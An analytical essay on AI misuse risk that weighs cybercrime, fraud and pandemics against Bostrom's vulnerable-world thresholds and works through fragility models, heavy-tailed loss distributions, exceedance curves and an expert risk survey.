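Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive or fell trees chose to. Cybercrime also differs from global warming in that it is already a problem even though only a small fraction of the people who could commit it do. Most people with the skills refrain because they have a decent job, a conscience or a fear of prison.

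AI could greatly increase the number of people who are able to attack, but even if hacking became as common as driving, each hacker would have to do a lot of damage to reach the benchmark. Suppose a billion people had a tool that did all the difficult work. If one in a thousand used it, each of those million attackers would have to destroy $60 million of output a year. If half used it, each would have to destroy $120,000 a year, which is about what eight people produce in a year at the world average.

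The defenders' behavior fits Type-2b better. A company that puts off a security update saves a little money and slightly helps attackers, who may use its machines to reach its customers. Manheim makes this argument about resilience in general in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so it has no financial reason to care about the further losses its failure would cause other people, and it spends less on preventing failure than would be best for society. Manheim compares this to Bostrom's climate example. On this view, the many ordinary people whose slight damage adds up mostly run the computers, and only a few of them break in.

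### Addition, cascades and lost resilience

One could argue that limited harms threaten civilization through any of three mechanisms, which are not equally plausible. One is simple addition. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, proposes that harms to individuals should count as "societal-scale" when they are widespread enough. This is a reasonable test for a social problem, and cybercrime probably meets it already, but it is a much lower standard than devastation. If harms simply add up, the ten-thousandth attack does no more harm than the first, so the total can grow only as fast as the number of attacks and the harm each one does.

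A cascade is more dangerous, because one failure causes others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls such pathways non-linear. When the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another, minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. *TASRA* cites the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from several companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

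Chin includes cyber offense among six catastrophic risks from AI, but his standard for a catastrophe is lower than Bostrom's. He gives several million deaths as an example, which is hundreds of times fewer than 1.245 billion.

Manheim uses a simple formula to show why dependence matters. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each part i has an independent chance F_i of failing, the chance that the whole system fails is

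**1 − (1 − F_1) × (1 − F_2) × … × (1 − F_N)**

If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Most real systems are safer than this because they have substitutes for some of their parts. But the substitutes may share a weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car companies discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

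Farming shows how dependence grows. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could often borrow from neighbors if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers. Manheim suggests that if the servers failed, a corn farmer might be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farmer might not know how much feed there was or what to order.

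He generalizes this into the fragile world hypothesis: if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. In terms of Bostrom's urn, enough white and gray balls could destroy civilization together even if none of them is black. The hypothesis depends on several assumptions, and Manheim says that it fails if any of these is false:

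- At least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less robust.
- Economic growth doesn't make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap.
- Weaknesses remain hard to find in advance.

For a failure to become a collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough for a lot of complexity to build up between them, and they must either spread between systems or share a cause.

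The shock need not be malicious. It could be a tsunami, a software error or a cyberattack, so Manheim concludes that neither better policing nor a narrower range of human motives would reduce this risk. That distinguishes a fragile world from a Type-1 vulnerability. But fragility could also create a Type-1 vulnerability by increasing the damage from each attack. If a few people with laptops could set off a collapse that killed a billion, destruction would have become easy, even if their tools were no better than today's.

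Manheim treats modern computer networks as an exception because engineers designed them to be resilient. But the engineers planned for the faults they expected. Attackers can look for unexpected ones, and backup machines help little if they all run the same flawed software.

The remaining mechanism is a slow loss of resilience. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a superintelligent AI system taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

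Her main example is set in 2040. By then, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals routinely break into household devices, and surveillance is everywhere. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Riots break out among people who no longer trust one another, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

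This story is weaker support for the accumulation of limited harms than it seems, because the cyberattack at the end is far larger than any on record and might devastate a healthy society too. Kasirzadeh says more generally that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society is fragile, and an example with a modest trigger would have tested that claim better.

She considers the objection that humanity survived the collapse of earlier civilizations and recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as people saw when Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic also showed how fast an economy can recover, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and was above its earlier level the next year. But the objection has less force against Bostrom's threshold, because devastation in his sense doesn't have to be permanent.

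Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes her account more realistic, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect warning signs. She leaves the critical thresholds for other work to determine. Her hypothesis therefore describes a way collapse could happen, but not how likely or how close it is.

Loss of trust is probably the most plausible part of the accumulative argument. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, describes how easily produced misinformation could make people distrust what they read online, which would make it harder to respond together to a global crisis. It offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a possible precedent, since a lack of information sources that both political sides trusted may have made more people reluctant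 to get vaccinated or wear masks.

The post also recommends using "structural" as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. A deepfake scam can then be misuse by a criminal and also contribute to a structural loss of trust. The post compares the structural approach to preventing avalanches that many hikers could start, where changing how steep the trails are may be easier than stopping every careless hiker.

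Kasirzadeh's and Manheim's arguments have different implications for frequent small attacks. On Kasirzadeh's account, a steady stream of disruptions wears society down. Manheim thinks that rare failures can be especially dangerous, because they give people time to keep building on a hidden weakness. By that reasoning, regular ransomware attacks might make the world safer, since they give companies a reason to keep backups that would also help in a much worse attack. Who is right probably depends on whether victims have the time and money to repair their systems before the next attack, which a large bank usually has but a small hospital may not.

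### Whether people can adapt in time

Projections that add up future attacks usually hold the damage from each attack fixed, but people can reduce it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this societal adaptation, which they define in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. The paper's examples include cyberterrorism. A waterworks could prepare for such an attack by keeping its pump controls off the internet, detecting intruders quickly, and training staff to run the pumps by hand.

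In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much of their hope in this kind of defense. They argue that a model often can't recognize misuse, because it lacks the context. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or from a criminal planning to steal passwords. Email filters, browsers and operating systems can still stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that powerful AI tools often help defenders more than attackers.

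In reply to Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual, systemic harms deserve more attention than a sudden AI takeover, but they think such harms are "unlikely to be existential". They also note that her account still depends largely on cyberattackers and other malicious people, whereas they worry more about people and companies pursuing their ordinary interests. Their conclusion is only about existential catastrophe, so gradual harms might still reach Bostrom's lower threshold.

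The history of computer security supports their view. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how self-spreading worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded with automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers or the internet. For years, automated programs have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these programs, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

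One objection is that adaptation may be too slow this time, and the follow-up essay contains much of the evidence for this. When computer worms first appeared, attackers had a huge advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the labor market slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology, but they admit that attackers don't have to wait for this. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly defended, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming.

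Past success in adapting may also be a poor guide to the future. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. If AI is different, people's success in coping with worms is only modest evidence that they will cope with autonomous attackers.

Whether people would adapt too slowly depends on which of Bostrom's benchmarks we use. The economic one requires output to stay down for more than a decade, which would give people time to replace a great deal of software and disconnect whatever they couldn't protect. Two or three very bad years could cost trillions of dollars and still fall far short of it. The death benchmark has no minimum duration, and if the power failed across many countries for months, a great many people would die before anyone had adapted. The worry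 about slow adaptation is therefore fairly weak for a stream of limited attacks and much stronger for a rare attack on infrastructure, whose harm would no longer be limited.

### Fraud and harassment

AI-assisted fraud is misuse, and it is even further from Type-1 than cyberattacks are, since it mostly moves money instead of destroying output. People have the motive to commit fraud that Type-2b requires, but only a small minority do, and the total harm is far too small to qualify. Fraud could do serious economic damage if cloned voices and faces made people unwilling to deal with anyone they hadn't met, which is the kind of loss of trust that the accumulative argument describes. The honest business lost this way could be worth many times more than the thefts, but reported losses don't include it because people don't report purchases they decided not to make.

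Sexual deepfakes and harassment are also misuse. Many of the people who make these images are ordinary classmates or former partners with an app, so in that respect they resemble Bostrom's drivers more than ransomware gangs do. The harm is still far below his threshold. Nonlethal harms can count towards it, but if we judged 100 cases of harassment to be as bad as one death, it would take 124.5 billion cases to reach the threshold, or 15 for every person alive. This doesn't mean that governments should leave the problem to gradual adaptation. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

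### Facts that would change the classification

These judgments depend on how the technology and its users behave now, so new evidence could change them.

| New evidence | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|
| Records show that no person directed an attack or intended any harm | The attack is not misuse |
| A small group can destroy power or water equipment in many countries, and replacements take months | Cyberattacks could become a Type-1 vulnerability if enough people are willing to do this |
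| Only governments can do such damage, and they have a reason to | The vulnerability is Type-2a |
| A large share of the people who can attack choose to, and output falls by more than half for over a decade | Cyberattacks fit Type-2b |
| Fraud makes people stop trading with strangers, and output falls by more than half for over a decade | Fraud fits Type-2b if very many ordinary people commit it |

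The accumulative argument is harder to test, because an attack could look limited while leaving society weaker. Recovery times would be one useful measure. A cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production for about five weeks in 2025. If similar companies took five months to recover from similar attacks in 2030, that would suggest resilience was falling. Recovery in five days would suggest that adaptation was outpacing the damage, even if attacks had become much more common.

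## How mixing small and extreme harms changes a risk estimate

AI misuse includes both faked photographs and engineered pandemics, so any estimate of its total risk has to combine harms of very different sizes. The estimate can be the number of incidents, the expected loss, or the chance that losses exceed some amount. People often confuse these measures, but a policy that greatly improves one may barely change another.

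### One example, three measures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI misuse takes only two forms. Class A is 10,000 cyberattacks a year that cost $1 million each, or $10 billion in total. Class B is a catastrophe, such as a long failure of power grids on several continents, that would cost $50 trillion and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any year. That loss is about five months of world output, which would be far worse than any cyberattack on record but less than a tenth of Bostrom's economic benchmark.

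The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Class B has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 trillion loss, so it contributes $50 billion a year. That figure is an average over a very long time, since in any one year the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a given period exceed a given amount, such as $1 trillion in one year.

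| Measure | Class A | Class B | Both together | Share from Class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents a year | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10,000.001 | 99.99999% |
| Expected loss a year | $10 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | 17% |
| Chance of losing more than $1 trillion in a year | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

Depending on the measure, Class A therefore makes up almost all of the problem, a sixth of it or none of it. All three results are correct. A police force deciding how many investigators to hire needs the count, while a government planning for a collapse of the power supply needs the exceedance probability.

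Now suppose that better software halves the number of cyberattacks. This looks like a great success, but the expected loss falls only from $60 billion to $55 billion, or by 8 per cent. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would cut the expected loss by 42 per cent, but the improvement would not show in the incident count.

AI risk models use similar quantities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, calculates expected loss as severity × probability × usage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separately estimates how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. Murray and colleagues add the number of attackers. Keeping these numbers separate lets readers see whether a large expected loss comes from many small attacks or one unlikely disaster.

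### What ten years of records would miss

Ten years of records would give a wrong estimate of the risk in the example. The chance that Class B doesn't happen in ten years is 0.999^10, or 99 per cent. The records would then contain 100,000 cyberattacks and no catastrophe, and the average yearly loss would be $10 billion, a sixth of the true expected loss. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the records would almost always contain exactly one catastrophe, and the average would be about $5 trillion a year, more than 80 times too high. Records would need to cover 693 years to have an even chance of including a Class B event.

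The same problem arises with earthquakes and floods. In *The global riskscape*, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNISDR, 2015) wrote that "most disasters that could happen have not happened yet".

The probability of Class B must therefore come from a model or expert judgment, and reasonable people may disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. If the yearly probability is 0.001 per cent, the total expected loss is $10.5 billion, and 95 per cent of it comes from the small attacks. If the probability is 1 per cent, the total is $510 billion, and the small attacks account for 2 per cent.

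Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement about Class B, because the chance of such a run is 99.99 per cent if the lower figure is right and 90 per cent if the higher one is. Better data on the small attacks wouldn't settle it either. A 10 per cent error in the cost of Class A changes the total by $1 billion, whereas the disagreement about Class B changes it by about $500 billion.

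### Either/or thresholds

A forecaster can avoid adding dollars to deaths by estimating the chance that harm crosses at least one of two thresholds, one for casualties and one for damage. The AI laws define a catastrophe this way. But the estimate may then depend almost entirely on whichever threshold is more likely to be crossed.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI misuse causes a loss of $100 billion in the next ten years and an independent 1 per cent chance that it kills a million people. The chance of at least one of these is

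**1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8 per cent**

If there were no chance of a million deaths, the answer would be 20 per cent. If the chance were 5 per cent, the answer would be 24 per cent. So a forecaster who thinks mass death is five times as likely, at 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, gives an answer only about three percentage points higher. Raising the estimated chance of the financial loss from 20 to 23 per cent would have nearly the same effect.

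In reality, the two events would hardly be independent, because an attack that killed a million people would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion. If every such attack did, and the chance of the financial loss were still 20 per cent, the combined answer would also be 20 per cent. The clause about deaths would not change it, however likely those deaths were within that 20 per cent.

Either/or thresholds can still be useful in law, but it is a problem to quote the combined probability as a forecast of the worse event. Asking for the probability of each event separately, and of both happening together, would solve this.

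### Heavy tails

Real harms come in many more than two sizes. For some kinds of harm, events far above the average are so rare that we can ignore them. Adult height works like this, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law:

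**P(X > x) = (m / x)^a**

Here X is the size of an event, m is the smallest size the formula covers, and P(X > x) is the chance that an event is larger than x. The exponent a determines how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller a means a heavier tail.

Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance of killing more than a million people, and we want to know the chance that it kills more than 800 million, about a tenth of humanity. The new threshold is 800 times as high, so we divide the 1 per cent by 800^a.

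| Exponent a | A tenfold larger event is rarer by a factor of | Going from 1 million to 800 million deaths divides the probability by | A 1% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 28 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 | 10 | 800 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 640,000 | 1 in 64 million |

Two people could agree exactly on the chance of a million deaths and still differ by a factor of more than 20,000 on the chance of 800 million. So we can infer little about a high threshold from an estimate for a low one unless we also know how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

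The exponent also determines which events account for most of the expected loss. If a is 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute as much in total as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. If a is 2, each tenfold range contributes only a tenth as much as the range below it, so most of the expected loss comes from small events. If a is 0.5, each range contributes about three times as much as the one below, so most of the expected loss comes from the largest possible events.

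When a is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average loss. Actual losses have a limit, because there are only so many people and so much wealth, but the expected loss then depends on where we set that limit, which is usually the part of the distribution we know least about.

### Estimates for cyber losses

Researchers report tail exponents in several ways, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Many give the exponent of the probability density, which equals a + 1. The exponents below are all converted to a.

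The newest estimate comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. Insurers call a catastrophe a "cat", and a "kitten" is an event that hits more than one organization but costs less than $1 billion. The team used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents with a common cause. The search found more than 150 kittens and four already known cats. Because insurance payments don't show the full economic loss, the team ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year.

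The exponent was 0.74, which means that an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. The largest event by this measure was the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues assume a loss of $2 billion for an event of that size, and on that basis expect a loss of $200 billion about once in 206 years. They consider this manageable for insurers, because five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion.

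The estimate of 206 years is very uncertain. Refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data gave a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the average. Two alternative distributions with thinner tails fitted slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. The number of victims is also an imperfect guide to cost. CrowdStrike's faulty update ranked third by victims but had the highest estimated loss of the four catastrophes.

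Extending the same line to Class B's $50 trillion gives about one event in 7,500 years, or a yearly chance of 0.013 per cent. That is within the range used earlier, but it is very weak evidence, because the event would be 25,000 times as large as anything in the data and the calculation assumes that whatever causes ordinary cyber incidents would also cause a global collapse.

Older studies of data breaches also found heavy tails. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost in each breach. With an exponent this low, the total number lost grows more than proportionally with time, because a longer period gives more chances for an enormous breach. A period ten times as long would have roughly 27 times as many lost identities.

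The size of a breach is limited because the number of identities to steal is finite. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts the natural maximum for one breach in the tens of billions of records, and breaches of over a billion had already happened by then. For large hacks since 2014, a Pareto distribution with an upper limit fitted about as well as a lognormal distribution, whose tail gets thinner as events get larger. The data could not show which was right, but the choice greatly affects risk estimates for events larger than any so far.

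AI could change these estimates in two ways. If it lets criminals launch twice as many attacks of the same kinds, large events become twice as frequent, and the $200 billion loss would occur about once a century. If AI also helps each attack spread further, the exponent falls, and the largest events increase most. The claims data that Henderson and colleagues used end in 2024, before the ARTEX attacks, so they can't show whether either change has happened.

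### Estimates for terrorist attacks

Terrorism is a useful comparison because the harm is deliberate and there are records of how many people each attack killed. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that deaths per attack since 1968 followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.4, so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer.

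Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this pattern to ask whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data, was an outlier. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random resamples, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each, and calculated how likely it was that so many attacks would include at least one as deadly as the attack on New York.

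The estimated probability of an attack of that size over 40 years was 11 per cent with a lognormal tail, 19 per cent with a stretched exponential, and 30 to 35 per cent with a power law. The first two can also have heavy tails, but the probability of very large events eventually falls faster than under a power law. So such an attack was unlikely in any given year but not surprising over the whole period. The estimates differ by a factor of three even though the event was less than six times the size of the next largest. The highest estimate has a 90 per cent range of 18 to 67 per cent.

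Extrapolating to much larger death tolls gives absurd results. If the power law held up to 1.245 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold, we would expect one such attack in about nine billion years, twice the age of the Earth. Clauset and Woodard also fitted the attacks before 1998 separately. These were mainly international, and their distribution had a heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.9. Extrapolating from that fit gives one attack in about four million years, roughly 2,000 times as often.

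We can't learn much about a pathogen from either figure, because almost all of the attacks used bombs, guns or fire, which don't spread from person to person.

### From fraud to pandemics

There are far more records of fraud than of terrorism, which is a reason to use them in a risk estimate. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimates a tail exponent of about 1.2 for a set of cybercrime complaints, 87 per cent of which were about fraud, and about the same for the fraud complaints alone. The paper describes these tails as extremely heavy but states that there is too little data for a definite conclusion.

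| Source | What it measures | Exponent a | A tenfold larger event is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost in a data breach | 0.7 | 5 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims of a shared cyber incident | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Damage in cybercrime complaints, mostly fraud | 1.2 | 17 |
| Clauset and Woodard | Deaths in a terrorist attack | 1.4 | 25 |

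It would be a mistake to apply the exponent for fraud to pandemics. That exponent describes how much money people have and how much of it criminals manage to take. Data on fraud doesn't help us estimate a pandemic's size, which depends on how easily the pathogen spreads, how many of the infected die, and how quickly people respond.

Extrapolating from small harms to extreme ones fails even within fraud. Suppose a million frauds a year cost more than $10,000 each and the exponent is 1.2. The formula predicts a fraud of over $1 trillion about once in 4,000 years, although no victim has that much money to transfer. For pandemics, the formula could easily underestimate extreme harm, because one infection can cause millions more.

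We also can't infer how often people will try to make a pathogen from how often they commit fraud. Millions of people might be willing to cheat a stranger out of $10,000, but very few of them would want to kill a stranger, let alone a billion. Adding another 100,000 scams to the database would make the estimate for scams more precise, but we would know no more about the apocalyptic residual.

### The case for combining them

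The main statistical reason to pool small and large events is that large ones are too rare to study alone. Clauset and Woodard could draw useful conclusions about an attack that killed 2,749 people only because they had data on thousands of smaller ones. Clauset and colleagues argue that small and large terrorist attacks are consistent with a single distribution, and that the deadliest therefore need no special explanation.

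If every attack is a draw from the same distribution, preventing small attacks also makes large ones less likely. Clauset and Woodard made this assumption in their forecast for 2012 to 2021. They put the chance of another attack as deadly as the one on New York at 19 to 46 per cent if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400. In the example with Classes A and B, halving the small attacks did not affect the large one because the example treats the classes as separate.

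AI misuse probably falls somewhere in between, since the same models and some of the same attackers could cause harms of very different sizes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage. If it does, there are 16,000 small cyberattacks a year and a 0.19 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If it doesn't, there are 4,000 attacks and a 0.01 per cent chance. The averages are the same as before: 10,000 attacks, a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe and an expected loss of $60 billion.

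If we mix small and extreme harms in one estimate, the number of small attacks becomes evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Counting 16,000 of them in a year should nearly double our estimate of that chance, and counting 4,000 should cut it by 90 per cent. Real counts would be much harder to interpret, because better detection can also raise them. The link is most plausible when both harms require the same ability. A group that learns to break into hundreds of companies may be able to break into power companies too, but a rise in voice-cloning scams is very little evidence of who can grow a virus.

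Small incidents can also warn of large ones more directly. *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants* (Lees, 1982) described the worst accident at a chemical plant as a lesser accident followed by the failure of something that should have contained it. If the containment fails one time in 100, there will be 99 lesser accidents on average before the worst one, and only about a 10 per cent chance of fewer than ten. If it fails half the time, the worst accident has an even chance of happening without a lesser accident before it.

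Lees found both kinds of hazard in an official assessment of Canvey Island, an industrial area near London. Accidents at a liquefied gas jetty would usually be near misses with no casualties outside the site, but the sudden failure of an ammonia tank would usually harm people outside the site. He thought it highly undesirable to leave such a low-warning hazard in place and recommended changing it to give more warnings.

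Cyberattacks on infrastructure should give a fair amount of warning, since intruders often get into a network without managing to damage any equipment. An engineered pathogen may give much less, because a small group working in private might fail several times unnoticed before succeeding. Following Lees's advice would mean creating more chances to notice an attempt, for example by having companies that make DNA to order report suspicious requests.

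### The case against combining them

When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon instead of pooling all attacks, their estimate of the probability of an attack as deadly as the one on New York rose from 35 to 56 per cent. The ranges around the two estimates overlap, so the difference may be partly chance. But the pooled curve had a slight bend that could come from mixing different kinds of attack.

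Explosives alone had a 37 per cent chance of producing such an attack, and chemical and biological weapons had a 2.3 per cent chance. Leaving out chemical and biological weapons lowers the combined figure only from 56 to 55 per cent, and doubling their chance raises it to 57. The combined figure would therefore be a poor way to notice that biological weapons were becoming easier to make, which is the same problem as with either/or thresholds. The method works well for the question it was meant to answer, about attacks of any kind since 1968.

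Clauset and Woodard also assume that the process behind attacks stays roughly the same over time, and they warn that changes in technology make this unlikely in the long run. Bostrom's hypothesis is about such a change, so records of earlier weapons can't rule it out.

Pooling small and extreme harms makes sense when the same attackers and methods produce both, and when the estimate doesn't go far beyond the largest event on record. Both conditions probably hold for ransomware attacks on small and large companies, but neither holds when ransomware is pooled with pandemics.

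### A curve instead of a single number

Engineers who assess dangerous industries have faced the same problem. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) rejected the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" because it treats a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one as equal whenever their products are the same. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. An analyst lists what could happen, how likely each scenario is and how bad it would be, then plots the chance of exceeding each level of damage.

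The result is an exceedance curve. When it shows deaths, engineers call it an FN curve, for frequency and number. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, the nuclear industry introduced these curves in the 1960s, and many other industries now use them to display and limit risk.

For Classes A and B, the curve gives the chance that total losses in a year exceed each amount:

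| Loss in one year | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| $60 trillion | 0% |

The curve starts at 100 per cent, drops to 0.1 per cent just above $10 billion, and stays flat until just above $50 trillion. The long flat part shows two separate kinds of harm with nothing in between. Halving the harm from small attacks moves the first drop from $10 billion to $5 billion, while halving the chance of the catastrophe lowers the flat part to 0.05 per cent, so the two changes can be told apart. The area under the curve is the expected loss, $60 billion, but the curve can't be recovered from that figure.

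Drawing the curve requires choosing between yearly total losses and losses from single incidents. The chance that total losses exceed $1 billion in a year is 100 per cent, but the chance that a single incident's losses do is 0.1 per cent. The state AI laws use single incidents, while Bostrom adds up harm across incidents, so they would need different curves.

Disaster researchers can draw the risk curve even when records cover only part of it. They distinguish "extensive" risk, which comes from frequent, less severe events, from "intensive" risk, which comes from rare, severe ones, as PreventionWeb's *Intensive and extensive risk* explains. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2011* used recorded losses for the small events and computer models of earthquakes and tropical cyclones for the large ones, then joined the two curves.

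In Colombia, the models underestimated small losses and the records underestimated large ones. A curve that combined the two for Mexico showed that the government should expect to lose more than $1 million at least 50 times a year, more than $300 million at least once a year, and more than $1 billion at least once every six years. In 21 countries, frequent, less severe events had caused 80 per cent of the recorded damage to roads and 46 per cent of the damage to schools, so a government that planned only for a great earthquake would have missed much of the damage.

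The same approach could work for AI misuse, using records to estimate harm from fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, and models to estimate harm from infrastructure collapse and pandemics. But the records would cover a much smaller part of the curve. UNISDR trusted its disaster records for events that happen about once in 40 or 50 years, whereas the FBI has published only one year of figures for AI-related crime. The models would also be weaker, because nobody can test how many people would release a pathogen the way engineers can test how a building behaves in an earthquake.

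Kaplan and Garrick suggested showing this kind of uncertainty with a family of curves. For Class B, the flat part would be at 0.001 per cent on one curve, 0.1 per cent on another and 1 per cent on a third. A reader could then see that the experts agree about the small attacks but disagree about the catastrophe.

They also kept different kinds of damage separate, proposing a surface that gives the chance of exceeding both a given number of deaths and a given financial loss, rather than converting deaths into dollars. Their example was a train carrying spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. The chance that at least one person received a small dose of radiation was about 12 in a million, and the chance that at least 1,000 people each received a dose 1,000 times as large was under 3 in a million. Readers can use such a surface to calculate the chance of one harm or the other, and can still see the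 less likely harm.

A risk curve can't include a scenario that nobody has thought of. Critics of nuclear power raised this objection, and Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add an "other" category and assign it a probability. Analysts can always use the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet as evidence. "Other" may be a small part of the risk for a well-understood chemical plant, but it could be most of the risk for Bostrom's hypothesis, since nobody has yet discovered the kind of technology it describes.

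## What expert surveys and risk models report when harms are mixed

Most published estimates of AI risk give one number for each category rather than a curve, so a reader has to look up how much harm each category covers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives such numbers for 24 kinds of AI risk, based on the judgments of 272 experts.

### A survey of 272 experts

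The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This should remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding the question and leave the real ones. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of members were from Europe or North America.

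The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT repository. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For example, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 93 in fraud. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards against AI risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective safeguards.

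The scale describes ten kinds of harm at each level. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
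| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

Weapons and cyberattacks are a single category, and the experts on average gave it a 21.0 per cent chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. The 95 per cent interval runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. It reflects how much the average depends on which experts took part, and doesn't tell us whether those experts are right. Here are the five risks with the highest average severity:

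| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

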